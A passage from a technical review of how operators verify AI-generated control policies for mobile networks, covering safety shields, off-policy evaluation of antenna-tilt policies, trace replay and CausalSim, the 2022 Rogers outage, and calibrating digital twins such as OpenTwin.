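Comparing the last two rows isolates the shield's effect better than anything in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The shield reduced violations by about three quarters and throughput by just under 2%. The violation rate with the shield was still 0.40%, so Basaran and Dressler overstate their results when they claim in their introduction that it eliminates violations. Most of the improvement over the single agent came from adding the second agent, which reduced violations from 7.30% to 1.66% without the shield. The two agents also had a higher overall score without the shield (0.992) than with it (0.974), though Basaran and Dressler do not define this score.

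Basaran and Dressler report that the shield blocked 7.53% of unsafe actions and clipped 42.60% of risky proposals. Both figures are probably percentages of all proposals, since the first would otherwise mean that most unsafe actions got through. If so, the shield blocked or clipped about half of all proposals, although the unshielded system had violations only 1.66% of the time. Most of those proposals would probably have done no harm. Clipping a share by a few points is a much milder error than refusing an action, which may be why so many interventions reduced throughput so little. Basaran and Dressler did not count false refusals either.

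### Checks inside and outside the control path

VeriRAN applies the same rules to every action. Sharma also puts the check between the model's output and the network, but makes its strictness depend on what could go wrong. The system scores each decision on six factors, including how much of the network it affects, which service it affects and how easily the operator can reverse it. With Sharma's default weights, if an autonomous agent makes a small, easily reversed change to one ordinary broadband cell, the change scores 7 out of 21 and needs only a check against permitted ranges. Deactivating a cell that carries emergency service scores at least 12 and requires a separate validator.

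Sharma's validators can return "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain", whereas Singh and colleagues' verifier has no "uncertain" verdict. Its nearest equivalent is a call for retraining, which implies that the policy generator's model is wrong even when the error may be in the reference. The check against permitted ranges is the only one of Sharma's checks that is fast enough for the near-real-time RIC. Sharma assesses the scheme by listing which known threats it covers, so the scheme has no measured error rates.

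A verifier can also run beside the control path and monitor decisions. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) proposes an audit xApp that examines each decision made by the xApps running alongside it. In one of its two modes, it only records its findings, so it cannot stop a harmful action. It also needs to read the internal activations of the models it audits, which would be difficult where vendors treat their models as proprietary.

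Soundrarajan and colleagues placed a small decision-tree verifier beside the slicing agent. The tree infers which slice a user belongs to from the user's KPIs alone, and a mismatch suggests that conditions have drifted or that the agent has learned something wrong. The tree was right 82% of the time for an agent trained to maximise data rates and 91% for one trained to keep queues short. This tests whether the agent's behaviour is consistent with its training. Such a test might not have detected the problem in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because the predictor was applying what it had learned and the problem came from a change in a neighbour.

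*SlicePlanner* (2026) checks each action before and after applying it. It predicts a range for each KPI instead of a single value, and accepts an action only if the lowest predicted data rate and the highest predicted latency both meet the slice's requirements. An action that looks acceptable on average can therefore be rejected because its outcome is too uncertain. If another slice gets worse once the action is running, the system restores the previous settings. Users of that slice may notice the drop in performance before the rollback, whereas Singh and colleagues' verifier checks the neighbour before any user moves.

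## Judging a new policy from historical data

An operator's records cost little to keep and come from the real network, but they describe what happened under old policies, while a verifier has to judge a policy that may never have run. The verifier can use the records in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Use of the records | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Normal band | Is this KPI value usual for this cell at this time? | Usual values are acceptable |
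| Replay | What would the new policy have done with the recorded traffic? | The traffic would have been the same under the new policy |
| Off-policy evaluation | How well would the new policy have performed on average? | The old policy sometimes took the same actions in similar situations |

### Normal bands

A normal band is the range of values that a KPI usually takes. Singh and colleagues' historical baseline is one example. Suppose a cell's throughput at 8 p.m. has stayed between 55 and 70 Mbps for two months. If the policy generator forecasts 40 Mbps after a change, that is a reason to reject the change. A forecast of 90 Mbps is even further outside the band, so a verifier that only measures distance from normal would reject that change too, even though higher throughput is an improvement.

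For many KPIs, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better, so the verifier cannot rely on direction alone to decide which departures to ignore. For example, PRB utilization near zero may mean that an energy-saving policy has emptied a cell as intended, or that a fault has cut off the cell's users.

A policy can also do harm while throughput stays within the band. If the cell would have reached 70 Mbps tonight and the policy holds it at 56, users lose a fifth of their throughput, but the reading still looks ordinary. Checking against the band misses this loss because the band doesn't estimate what throughput would have been without the policy.

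### Estimating an effect from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how well another, called the target policy, would perform.

*Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020) applies the idea to antennas that an operator can tilt remotely. Tilting an antenna up extends coverage at the cell's edge, but it reduces capacity near the base station and causes more interference in neighbouring cells.

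Each of their records has three parts:

- **The context, x**, consists of two alarm scores between 0 and 1, one for coverage and one for capacity. Higher scores are worse.
- **The action, a**, is to tilt the antenna up by a fixed step, tilt it down, or leave it alone.
- **The loss, δ**, measures how much worse the cell became. One definition is the larger alarm score after the action minus the larger score before it. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.3 before and 0.5 and 0.4 after, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, an improvement.

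Write λ(a|x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x, and π(a|x) for the same probability under the target policy. The aim is to estimate the average loss under π. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) does this by reweighting the N records:

R_IPS = (1/N) · Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / λ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · δᵢ

The propensity λ is the old policy's probability of taking the recorded action. The largest weights go to records of actions that the old policy rarely took and the new policy would often take.

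Suppose that, for a given pair of alarm scores, the old policy tilted the antenna up 10% of the time and the new policy would always tilt it up. Among 1,000 such records, the antenna was tilted up in about 100. The other 900 get a weight of zero because the new policy would never take those actions. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so together they count as 1,000 records. If the average loss across those 100 is −0.05, the estimate is (100 × 10 × −0.05)/1,000 = −0.05.

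This estimate is right on average, but any single one can be far off because traffic demand and people's movements also affect the KPIs. If these influences give individual losses a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 records has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, which is as large as the improvement. With 1,000 usable records, the standard error would be about 0.016. The number of usable records therefore matters more than the size of the archive.

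The direct method trains a model d(x, a) to predict the loss from the context and the action. It then averages the predictions for the actions that the new policy would take:

R_DM = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · d(xᵢ, a)

The model can pool records from similar contexts, so its estimates usually vary less than those of IPS. However, any systematic error in the model biases the estimate. If the model predicts −0.08 for up-tilts whose losses actually average −0.05, the estimate is −0.08. The model is most likely to be wrong about actions with few records, and a new policy may favour those actions.

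The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

R_DR = (1/N) · Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · d(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / λ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · [δᵢ − d(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

In the example, the model gives −0.08, but the 100 recorded up-tilts were 0.03 worse than it predicted. The correction adds (100 × 10 × 0.03)/1,000 = 0.03, which brings the estimate back to −0.05. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right. It also depends less on how many usable records the data happens to contain. With 110 up-tilts instead of 100, IPS gives −0.055 and the doubly robust estimator gives −0.047.

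*Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them* (Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) proposed this estimator for evaluating network policies. The estimator doesn't solve the noise problem, because the correction still multiplies the random part of each usable record by ten.

These formulas all produce averages over many situations, but a verifier often has to decide about one action in one situation. Bartulovic and colleagues warn that there may be too few records for particular subgroups. For example, if the neighbouring cell had a partial fault in 1% of the 1,000 records, only about ten records are relevant on a night when it has such a fault, and perhaps one of those shows an up-tilt.

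The formulas also treat each decision as separate. When one decision affects the next, an evaluator has to multiply the weights along the whole sequence. If the old policy had a 10% probability of making each of three consecutive decisions, the weight is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and about one recorded sequence in a thousand would match. The slicing agent that Soundrarajan and colleagues studied makes three decisions in 750 ms.

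### Actions the old policy never took

If the old policy never took an action in some context, λ is zero and calculating the IPS weight means dividing by zero. The method only works if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. A deterministic rule, which always takes the same action in the same context, fails this condition wherever the new policy differs from it.

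Suppose a rule always leaves the antenna's tilt unchanged when both alarm scores are 0.4. An up-tilt in that context might improve coverage or ruin service in the next cell, but the records would look the same either way, and collecting more under the same rule would not help. The direct method would still produce an estimate for the up-tilt, but only by extrapolating from other contexts. The doubly robust estimator would give the same estimate, because there are no up-tilt records in that context to correct the model.

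An operator can prepare for this by having the old policy choose at random, in a small share of cases, among actions known to be safe, and by logging the probability of each action. Some of these random choices will be worse than the policy's usual choice.

Vannella, Proutiere and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies*, worked out when records collected under a fixed policy are enough to find the best policy. They assume that an action's expected benefit is a linear function of two indicators, one for bad coverage and one for signal reaching too far into neighbouring cells. With a constant term, each of the three actions has three coefficients, for nine unknowns in total. If two sets of coefficients fit the records equally well but imply different best actions, no algorithm can use those records to determine which set is right.

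In their simulations, though, records from a deterministic rule were enough to determine all nine. The rule chose different actions in different contexts, so each action appeared in the records, and the linear assumption extended the results to contexts where the rule had chosen a different action.

The assumption therefore took the place of evidence missing from the records. Vannella and colleagues tested it on about 1.1 million simulated samples and found a typical error of 15% of the range of observed benefits. They collected these samples while running their algorithms, which chose tilts both randomly and adaptively. An operator whose only records come from a deterministic rule could not repeat this test in the contexts where it matters.

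### The antenna-tilt studies

The 2020 off-policy study used 309,435 records from real 4G (LTE) networks that ran a rule-based tilt policy. Vannella and colleagues estimated the rule's propensities from the records with a logistic regression. They trained one neural-network policy with IPS and another with the direct method on 70% of the records, tested both on the remaining 30% (lower scores are better), and repeated this over five random splits. Because the rule usually left the tilt unchanged, they also tested on a balanced subset in which the three actions appear equally often.

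| Policy | All test records | Balanced test records |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | −0.0001 | −0.079 ± 0.007 |
| Learned with IPS | −0.025 ± 0.018 | −0.104 ± 0.034 |
| Learned with the direct method | −0.103 ± 0.030 | −0.138 ± 0.029 |

The direct method did better in both tests. Vannella and colleagues attribute this to very high noise from outside influences in the data, which the IPS weights amplify. On the balanced records, the direct-method policy's lead over the existing rule is about twice its variation between splits, while the IPS policy's lead is smaller than its variation.

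Neither learned policy ran in a network, so these scores are estimates from historical data. Their size is also hard to interpret. The printed formula weights each matching record by 1/λ, as IPS does, but divides the total by the number of matching records instead of all records. In the worked example above, this would turn an average loss of −0.05 into −0.5. The formula therefore magnifies the score of a policy that often chooses rare actions. A negative score still indicates an estimated improvement, but the ranking of the policies could change under the standard formula.

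The propensities are also a weak point, because the regression used only the two alarm scores. If the rule also used other information, such as the state of a nearby cell, two records with the same scores but different actions may come from quite different situations, and the weights would not correct for that difference.

*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) deals with limited data by restricting the new policy. Its method, safe policy improvement, counts how often the old policy took each action in each kind of situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Among the other actions, it can choose whichever looks best.

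Suppose in some situation the old policy leaves the antenna alone 80% of the time, tilts it up 15% and tilts it down 5%. If there are three records of a down-tilt and the threshold is ten, the new policy must keep the down-tilt at 5%. It can give the remaining 95% to whichever of the other two actions has the better estimated outcome. An action the old policy never took has a count of zero and an old probability of zero, so the new policy never takes it either. A very high threshold reproduces the old policy everywhere, and a threshold of zero removes the restriction. A verifier could apply the same count to proposals from any policy generator and reject those with too few precedents.

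Vannella and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. A policy learned from only 100 records of a rule that an operator had used in a real network raised the average reward from −0.219 to −0.151, closing 87% of the gap to the best policy they found, which scored −0.141. The average over the worst 5% of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224. When the records came from a half-trained learning agent instead, the new policy closed only about a quarter of the gap.

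It is doubtful that the restriction produced these gains. The study reports that the learned policies beat the old ones with as few as 50 records, while the threshold was 100. No action can have 100 precedents among 50 records, so a policy that obeyed the restriction would have copied the old one. A possible explanation is that the restriction applies during training, while the final policy, as the paper defines it, samples actions according to their learned values. The formula for counting precedents also adds up distances between situations, so a dissimilar record counts for more than a similar one, which may be a misprint. When the records came from the rule, the results for the worst-served cell changed sharply with the threshold, so an operator would have to choose it carefully.

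These researchers wrote in 2020 that the risk of degraded service had kept reinforcement learning out of live tilt control. But by 2022, Vannella and colleagues cited an Ericsson report of performance gains in real networks. They studied how many records it takes to find a good policy. They proved lower bounds on this number that hold for any algorithm under their linear model, then measured how many records their own algorithms needed in a simulator. The table gives the average number needed to find, with 90% confidence, a policy whose benefit is within a given margin of the best policy's.

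| Source of the records | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 246 | 719 | 2,384 |
| Random tilts | 241 | 495 | 1,858 |
| Tilts chosen to fill gaps in the data | 226 | 445 | 1,545 |

At the smallest margin, an operator relying on the existing rule would need 54% more records than one free to choose informative tilts. Halving the margin roughly tripled the number of records needed from the rule.

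These numbers are small because the model has only nine unknowns, which all cells share, and because the simulator drew new tilts and user positions at random for every record. Successive records from a real cell resemble one another, so each adds less information and an operator would need more of them.

The algorithms stop only once the evidence reaches the required confidence. Vannella and colleagues point out that earlier tilt studies had no such rule and might have stopped with too little data. A verifier that uses historical records needs a similar rule so it can report insufficient data instead of giving its best guess.

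### Replaying traffic that the old policy shaped

Replay runs a new policy in software on a trace, which is a recording of past network conditions. It is simpler than simulating a whole network because only the component under test needs a model, and the trace supplies the rest. Replay gives wrong results when the old policy affected the conditions recorded in the trace.

Suppose a congested cell limited a user to 2 Mbps. If a new policy moves that user to a quieter cell, the replay adds 2 Mbps of traffic there. But with more room, the user's video might have switched to a higher quality and used 8 Mbps. The replay would then underestimate the load on the receiving cell, which is the quantity a verifier most needs.

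The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from internet video rather than radio control. A streaming service divides a video into chunks and stores each chunk at several quality levels. An adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the quality of the next chunk, usually based on recent download speeds and how much video the player has buffered.

*Pitfalls of data-driven networking* (Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro, 2020) gives a small example. A connection runs at either 1 or 2 megabytes per second. The algorithm requests a 1-megabyte chunk when the connection is slow and a 2-megabyte chunk when it is fast, so every download takes one second. In the records, chunk size appears to have no effect on download time, but a 2-megabyte chunk on the slow connection would take two seconds. The connection's speed is a hidden confounder because it influences both the choice of chunk size and the download time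 but is not recorded.

Radio records can mislead in the same way. If engineers moved 30% of a cell's users only when the neighbouring cell was quiet, the records will show no harm from large moves, and a policy that makes the same move at a busy time will look safe. A verifier can adjust for the neighbour's load if the records include it, but not for conditions that nobody measured.

Sruthi and colleagues then simulated a connection that alternates between 1 and 2 Mbps in a five-second cycle, and predicted download times from records of earlier downloads. Replaying the recorded speeds produced errors of up to about 20%, even when the player had chosen qualities at random. Random choice prevents the connection's state from influencing which size the player requests. But each recorded speed is an average over the time that download took, and a chunk of another size would have covered a different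 part of the cycle.

A method that inferred where in the cycle each download began was much more accurate than replay. With records from an adaptive algorithm, its median error was almost 10 percentage points lower. However, the researchers gave it both speeds and the length of the cycle, which an operator would not know.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem with real data and without assuming a known pattern. The data came from Puffer, a research video service that randomly assigns each viewing session to one of several algorithms. Over more than ten months, Puffer logged over 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunks under five algorithms. The researchers left out one algorithm's sessions, predicted its behaviour from the other records, and compared the prediction with what happened in the omitted sessions.

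Ordinary replay assumes that the download speed would have been the same for any chunk size. When Alomar and colleagues replayed one algorithm on another's traces, the predicted buffer levels looked more like those of the algorithm that had produced the traces than those of the algorithm being replayed. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that prefers small chunks tends to record lower speeds, and its traces make the network look slower than it is.

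CausalSim tries to separate the underlying condition of the network from the effect of the algorithm's choices. It trains three neural networks together:

1. One infers a hidden condition from each recorded choice and download speed.
2. Another predicts, from that condition alone, which algorithm was running.
3. The last predicts the next buffer level from the hidden condition, the current buffer level and the choice.

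Because the algorithms were assigned at random, they all faced the same mix of conditions. If the second network can identify which algorithm was running from the inferred conditions, those conditions still contain some of that algorithm's influence. Training therefore adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance, while keeping the buffer predictions accurate. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim keeps the inferred conditions and substitutes the new algorithm's choices.

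CausalSim's error in predicting the distribution of buffer levels was, on average, 53% lower than that of ordinary replay and 61% lower than that of a standard learned model. For the share of viewing time lost to stalls, its errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for replay and 29% to 187% for the learned model. Its advantage was greatest where the old and new algorithms made very different choices. The learned model was slightly better in about 30% of the comparisons, but those were easy cases in which the two algorithms behaved alike. CausalSim also ranked two closely matched algorithms in the wrong order, so it would be unreliable for judging small differences.

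Alomar and colleagues also ran a live test, which none of the tilt studies did. They used CausalSim to evaluate more than 150 variants of two algorithms in two days and chose a retuned version of one of them, BOLA1. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA, a common alternative, while CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version. When the researchers ran both on Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more. A verifier using ordinary replay would therefore have rejected the better policy. The test covered only one variant on one service, and network conditions had changed since the original records, so the match between 58% and 43% is only approximate.

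The main obstacle for a mobile operator is the randomised trial that CausalSim needs. In an A/B test, the usual form of such a trial, engineers give a small random share of traffic to a new algorithm and compare the results with those for the rest. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) mentions shares of 1% or 5%. CausalSim's trial does not have to include the new policy, so the operator can use only policies it already trusts. But the trial needs several sufficiently different policies, and the operator has to repeat it when the network changes substantially.

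CausalSim also assumes that an algorithm's choices do not affect the hidden conditions. This is reasonable for one viewer's video on a large shared link but doubtful for a policy that moves 30% of a cell's users, because moving them changes load and interference for everyone in the neighbouring cell. Alomar and colleagues' only other test used simulated computer servers, so it does not show how well the method would work for radio control.

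### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Operators also use historical records informally, when a run of successful changes makes the next one seem safe. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost wireless and wired services, and full restoration took about 26 hours. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the CRTC, Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a configuration change. Staff tidying the configuration of some routers deleted a filter that had prevented a flood of routing information. People, not a learned policy, made the change, and the company's process for auditing changes failed to flag the error, according to Xona Partners.

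The change was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had initially rated the whole upgrade as high risk. The review published by the CRTC found that a risk-assessment algorithm then lowered the sixth phase's rating to low because the earlier phases had gone well. At that rating, the change did not require additional scrutiny, approval from more senior managers or laboratory tests.

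Five successful phases were evidence about the changes made in those phases, but they were weak evidence of how the network would behave without the filter, just as records of one antenna action are weak evidence about another. Even if every phase had carried the same risk, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a procedure that fails 45% of the time still succeeds five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A verifier that becomes more lenient after a series of good outcomes could also give past successes too much weight, unless it first checks that the new action resembles the earlier ones.

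Rogers says it has since installed a new risk-assessment algorithm (CBC, 2024). The CRTC concluded in a July 2024 letter to Rogers that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

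## Building a simulated reference that matches the live network

Historical records contain no evidence about an action that the network has never taken. A simulator can predict the effects of such an action, but only for the network it represents. To judge proposals for a live network, engineers have to fit the simulation to that network's measurements and keep updating it as the network changes. Tran, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond*, treat this continuous updating as the difference between a digital twin and a traditional simulator, which often runs offline on fixed assumptions.

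### What each kind of simulator reproduces

| Kind | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet-level simulator (ns-3) | Packets, queues, protocols and handovers | The radio conditions of a particular site; differences between commercial products | About 15 seconds per simulated second for a small network |
| Radio channel emulator (Colosseum) | Real radios and protocol software joined by an artificial channel | All but four signal paths per link | Real time, after offline preparation |
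| Ray-traced twin (NVIDIA Aerial) | Signal paths through a 3D model of the site | Objects missing from the model; network logic, unless another simulator supplies it | Heavy computation, which graphics processors speed up |
| Learned or closed-form model | A few KPIs | Whatever the training data or the formula omits | Microseconds for a simple formula |

A packet-level simulator usually draws its radio conditions from statistical models. *Sim2Field* (2025) notes that these models do not faithfully represent any specific place. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (López-Pérez, De Domenico et al., 2024) adds that the 5G module of ns-3 ignores differences in performance between commercial base stations and phones.

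Simulating a network at the packet level is also slow. Zhang and colleagues' twin, OpenTwin, runs on an ns-3 simulator for O-RAN. Simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six users took about 123 seconds. According to the run-time formula they fitted to 470 runs, doubling both the cells and the users makes a simulation take about 4.4 times as long.

An emulator avoids some of these simplifications by running the real protocol software. *Colosseum* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) describes a facility with 128 software-defined radios, each paired with a server. Programmable chips between the radios alter the signals as a real environment would. They model up to four signal paths per link, with delays of up to 5.12 microseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel about 1.5 km.

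Engineers prepare each scenario for the Colosseum emulator offline by tracing rays through a 3D model of the site, then replay it in real time, so in 2024 the emulated channel could not follow changes in a live network. Polese and colleagues check each scenario by sending a known signal through it, with an accuracy of 20 nanoseconds for delays and 0.5 dB for signal strengths. This check confirms that the emulator reproduces the ray tracer's output, but it can't show whether that output matches the real site.

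Ray tracing calculates how signals reflect and bend around the objects in a 3D model. NVIDIA describes its Aerial Omniverse Digital Twin as physically accurate and recommends it for testing every configuration change before deployment, but does not report how far its predictions differ from field measurements. A ray-traced model can also omit a lot, as this product did when it lacked vegetation, hilly terrain and calibrated building materials until releases 1.4 and 1.5.

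*oneTwin* (2026) reports errors for a ray-tracing simulator calibrated to a university campus. During a driving test, predicted signal strength differed from measurements by 7.81 dB on average, a factor of about six in power, and by as much as 46.96 dB. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (2025) explains that a simulator's map may omit objects, misplace them, or give them the wrong materials.

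One remedy is to adjust the materials until the simulated signal strengths match the measured ones. *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025) writes this as

Θ* = arg min ‖r̃(Θ) − r̂‖

where Θ is the set of material properties, r̂ the measured strengths at a number of locations and r̃(Θ) the simulated ones. The risk is that a wrong wall material may compensate for a missing building at those locations and make the predictions worse elsewhere.

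Learned models are much faster because, once trained, they can predict KPIs without rerunning a simulation. But *Toward Composable Network Digital Twins* (2026) points out that models trained on one whole network predict poorly when its topology or traffic changes substantially, and then need new training data. This is a drawback for a verifier because switching off a cell changes the topology.

### Inferring the configuration of a live network

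Most digital twins start from a hand-built model of the site. OpenTwin instead works backwards from KPIs to the simulator settings that could have produced them. These settings include bandwidth, packet size, distance between sites, user speed and handover rules.

Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator 300 times with different known settings and trained models to infer the settings from the resulting KPIs. Boosted decision trees, which are many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, did most of the inference. A small neural network handled settings whose effects appear in the order of the readings. For some of the settings, the table gives the average error of whichever model had the lower one.

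| Setting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Packet size | 4.4% |
| Bandwidth | 10.8% |
| Interval between reports | 11.4% |
| Maximum user speed | 39.6% |
| Minimum user speed | 86.2% |
| Buffer size | 126.3% |

Buffer size is the amount of data that can wait in a queue before the base station starts dropping packets. In the test runs, the queues stayed far below their maximum, so the KPIs would have been the same with a buffer twice as large. Similarly, a handover threshold that no user ever reaches has no effect on the KPIs.

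OpenTwin next runs the simulator with the inferred settings and variations on them, compares the simulated KPIs with the measured ones, and keeps the settings that match best. This search stops improving after about twenty runs. It reduced the average deviation from 18.9% to 10.3% on measurements it had not used. The same search only reached an average deviation of 40.5% when it started from the middle of each setting's range instead of the inferred values.

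Zhang and colleagues knew the true settings in this test and found that a better match did not mean more accurate settings. Only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values during the search, and the rest moved away. Many different configurations produce nearly the same KPIs, so the search cannot identify the correct one.

### Correcting the output as measurements arrive

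A deviation of about 10% is still large for a verifier that must check whether a cell will stay below a load limit. OpenTwin therefore corrects the simulator's output each time the network reports new KPIs. It uses two filters, which are formulas that estimate a correction from recent errors.

The Kalman filter treats the measured KPI as a scaled and shifted version of the simulated one:

x = αy + β + ε

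where y is the simulator's output, x the measurement and ε random noise. If the simulator gives a PRB utilization of 50% and the network reports 58%, a shift β of 8 percentage points would remove the error. The filter lets α and β change a little with every reading, and it adapts quickly when traffic jumps.

The recursive least squares filter suits gradual changes. It predicts the measurement from the simulator's latest output, several earlier outputs and a moving average, and gives each of these a coefficient. After every reading it updates the coefficients:

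new coefficients = old coefficients + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain determines how strongly one error changes the correction. A forgetting factor λ gives a reading from *n* steps ago a weight of λⁿ, so older readings count less. With λ = 0.99, a reading from 100 steps ago has about 37% the weight of the newest one. A lower λ lets the filter follow a changing network faster but makes it react more to noise.

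OpenTwin blends the two filters' predictions, giving more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate. After each reading, it multiplies each filter's weight by e^(−2h), where h is that filter's error on a scale from 0 to 1. It then transfers 5% of each weight to the other filter, so neither weight can fall to zero. If the filters start with equal weights and have errors of 0.1 and 0.6, their new weights are about 71% and 29%.

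Correction reduced the median KPI error from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5% across seven network sizes, ranging from 4 cells with 4 users to 16 cells with 16 users. In a separate comparison on 12 runs, the blend had an average error of 5.89%, compared with 8.72% for the Kalman filter alone and 10.59% for recursive least squares alone.

The network being matched in these tests was itself software, which avoids many of the difficulties of a real site. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenTwin on OpenAirInterface, which shares no code with the simulator, though its radio channel was still emulated. In twelve runs with steady conditions, average errors for the four KPIs that both systems reported ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%. In eight runs with a traffic change, they ranged from 9.8% to 20.3%, partly because one cell became idle and small absolute errors became large percentages.

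These figures measure how well the corrected twin predicts the next reading, which it can do without modelling the network correctly. If a cell's load barely changes, a filter can set α to zero and β to the recent load, and it will predict very accurately while ignoring the simulator. At five of the seven network sizes, the corrected error was no larger than the difference between two runs of the same configuration with different random numbers. Even a twin with perfect settings would show that difference, so part of the accuracy probably comes from following recent readings. Chronos-Bolt, a general forecasting model with no training on this data, had about the same error as the corrected twin. Zhang and colleagues reject it because it takes about 18 milliseconds per update, against 32 microseconds per KPI for the filters.

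### Detecting that the twin no longer fits

When the network changes too much for the filters, OpenTwin has to infer the settings again. It combines the percentage errors of all monitored KPIs into one weighted average, the deviation score. It then expresses the score as z, the number of standard deviations above its normal level. In one test the normal level was 2.813% and the standard deviation was 1.434%, so a score of 5.7% gives a z of about 2.

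A simple detector would raise an alarm whenever z crossed a fixed line. But the more often it checks, the more chances it has to cross the line by accident. OpenTwin's detector accumulates evidence over time instead. For one possible size of shift δ, measured in standard deviations, the statistic after *t* readings is

E = e^(δz₁ − δ²/2) × e^(δz₂ − δ²/2) × … × e^(δzₜ − δ²/2)

Each factor is the likelihood of the reading if the score has shifted by δ, divided by its likelihood if nothing has changed. With δ = 1, a normal reading of z = 0 multiplies E by 0.61, and a reading of z = 2 multiplies it by 4.5. OpenTwin raises an alarm when E reaches the inverse of the tolerated false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 1,000, and five consecutive readings of z = 2 cross it because 4.5⁵ is about 1,800. Since the size of a future shift is unknown, the full detector averages E over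 several values of δ, which can delay an alarm slightly.

Zhang and colleagues compared OpenTwin's detector with an ordinary statistical test over 5,000 readings in which nothing had changed. Both had a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%. When they were checked after every reading, the ordinary test raised a false alarm in 51.2% of trials and the detector in 2.3%. The detector needed about 69 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, but only 2.5 on average for a shift of three standard deviations.

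On the OpenAirInterface network, the detector caught five of the eight deliberate traffic changes one reading after they began. It also caught a traffic generator that had failed by accident. It missed one change that happened while the twin was already being reset. It missed the other two because the filters corrected for them before enough evidence accumulated.

Zhang and colleagues count those two as successes for the filters, but both also show a weakness. The detector monitors the error after correction, so a filter that adapts well can hide a change in the network. The KPIs still match, even though the simulator's settings no longer describe the live network. After an alarm, OpenTwin infers new settings, restarts the simulator and resets the filters. Its published algorithm does not repeat the twenty-run search then, so the new settings go into use with less testing than the original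 ones.

### A faster model for single actions

An xApp has at most a second to act, so OpenTwin cannot run a two-minute simulation for every proposal. Instead, it checks single actions with a simple formula, which takes about 7.5 microseconds including the approval step.

If an action moves no traffic, such as switching off an empty cell, the formula predicts no change in the KPIs. If a cell with users goes to sleep, the formula assigns all of that cell's traffic to the least-loaded neighbor that is still on. It then increases that traffic by a set factor and lowers the users' SINR by a fixed amount to account for their weaker signal.

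The formula's choice of neighbor could make its prediction too optimistic. Suppose the sleeping cell's traffic would take up 20% of a neighbor's capacity, and its two neighbors have loads of 30% and 60%. The formula adds the traffic to the less busy neighbor, so it predicts loads of 50% and 60%. But users normally move to the cell with the strongest signal, as they do under OpenTwin's own energy-saving xApp. If that cell is the busier neighbor, its load will reach 80%.

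The corrected simulator's accuracy figures therefore do not apply to this formula. OpenTwin's approval gate accounts for the formula's errors by widening the predicted range based on how wrong earlier predictions were.

### Two configurations with the same load

OpenTwin's search for settings exposed a problem that would remain even with a full simulation of every action. Several values of a setting may fit today's measurements equally well but lead to different predictions about an action. A setting is identifiable if only one value fits the measurements.

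Suppose cells A and B have 100 resource blocks each. Cell A carries 30 Mbps using 30 blocks, and cell B uses 40 blocks. An energy-saving policy would switch off cell A. In one configuration, A's users are between the two cells and would receive a good signal from B. In the other, they are the same distance from A but on the side away from B, so each block in B would carry half as much of their data. The example ignores interference.

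| | Users between the cells | Users on the far side of A |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A's utilization today | 30% | 30% |
| Cell B's utilization today | 40% | 40% |
| Data per block from cell B | 1 Mbps | 0.5 Mbps |
| Blocks that A's traffic needs in B | 30 | 60 |
| Cell B's utilization with A off | 70% | 100% |

With a limit of 85%, the policy is safe in one configuration and unsafe in the other. A twin with the wrong configuration would still match every load measurement perfectly, so the filters would have no error to correct and the drift detector would find no drift. Another year of the same measurements would not help as long as cell A stayed on.

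Phones regularly report the signal strength of neighboring cells, and these reports could settle the question. López-Pérez and colleagues use them to estimate where each user would go if a cell shut down. The operator could also run a small trial by moving 3 Mbps of A's traffic to B. This would increase B's utilization to 43% in one configuration and 46% in the other, with little risk in either.

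Liu and colleagues propose describing twins with state-space models, which control engineers use to relate a system's hidden state to its inputs and measurements. This would let engineers analyze identifiability mathematically before relying on a twin.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) proves more generally that observational data cannot certify that a twin correctly predicts the effects of actions without strong assumptions, such as that nothing unmeasured influenced both the past actions and their outcomes. The paper therefore proposes looking for specific cases where the twin is wrong. In the example, one night with cell A off and cell B at 100% would rule out the first configuration, but no number of nights with cell A on could confirm it.

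### Overloads, users' reactions and vendors' counters

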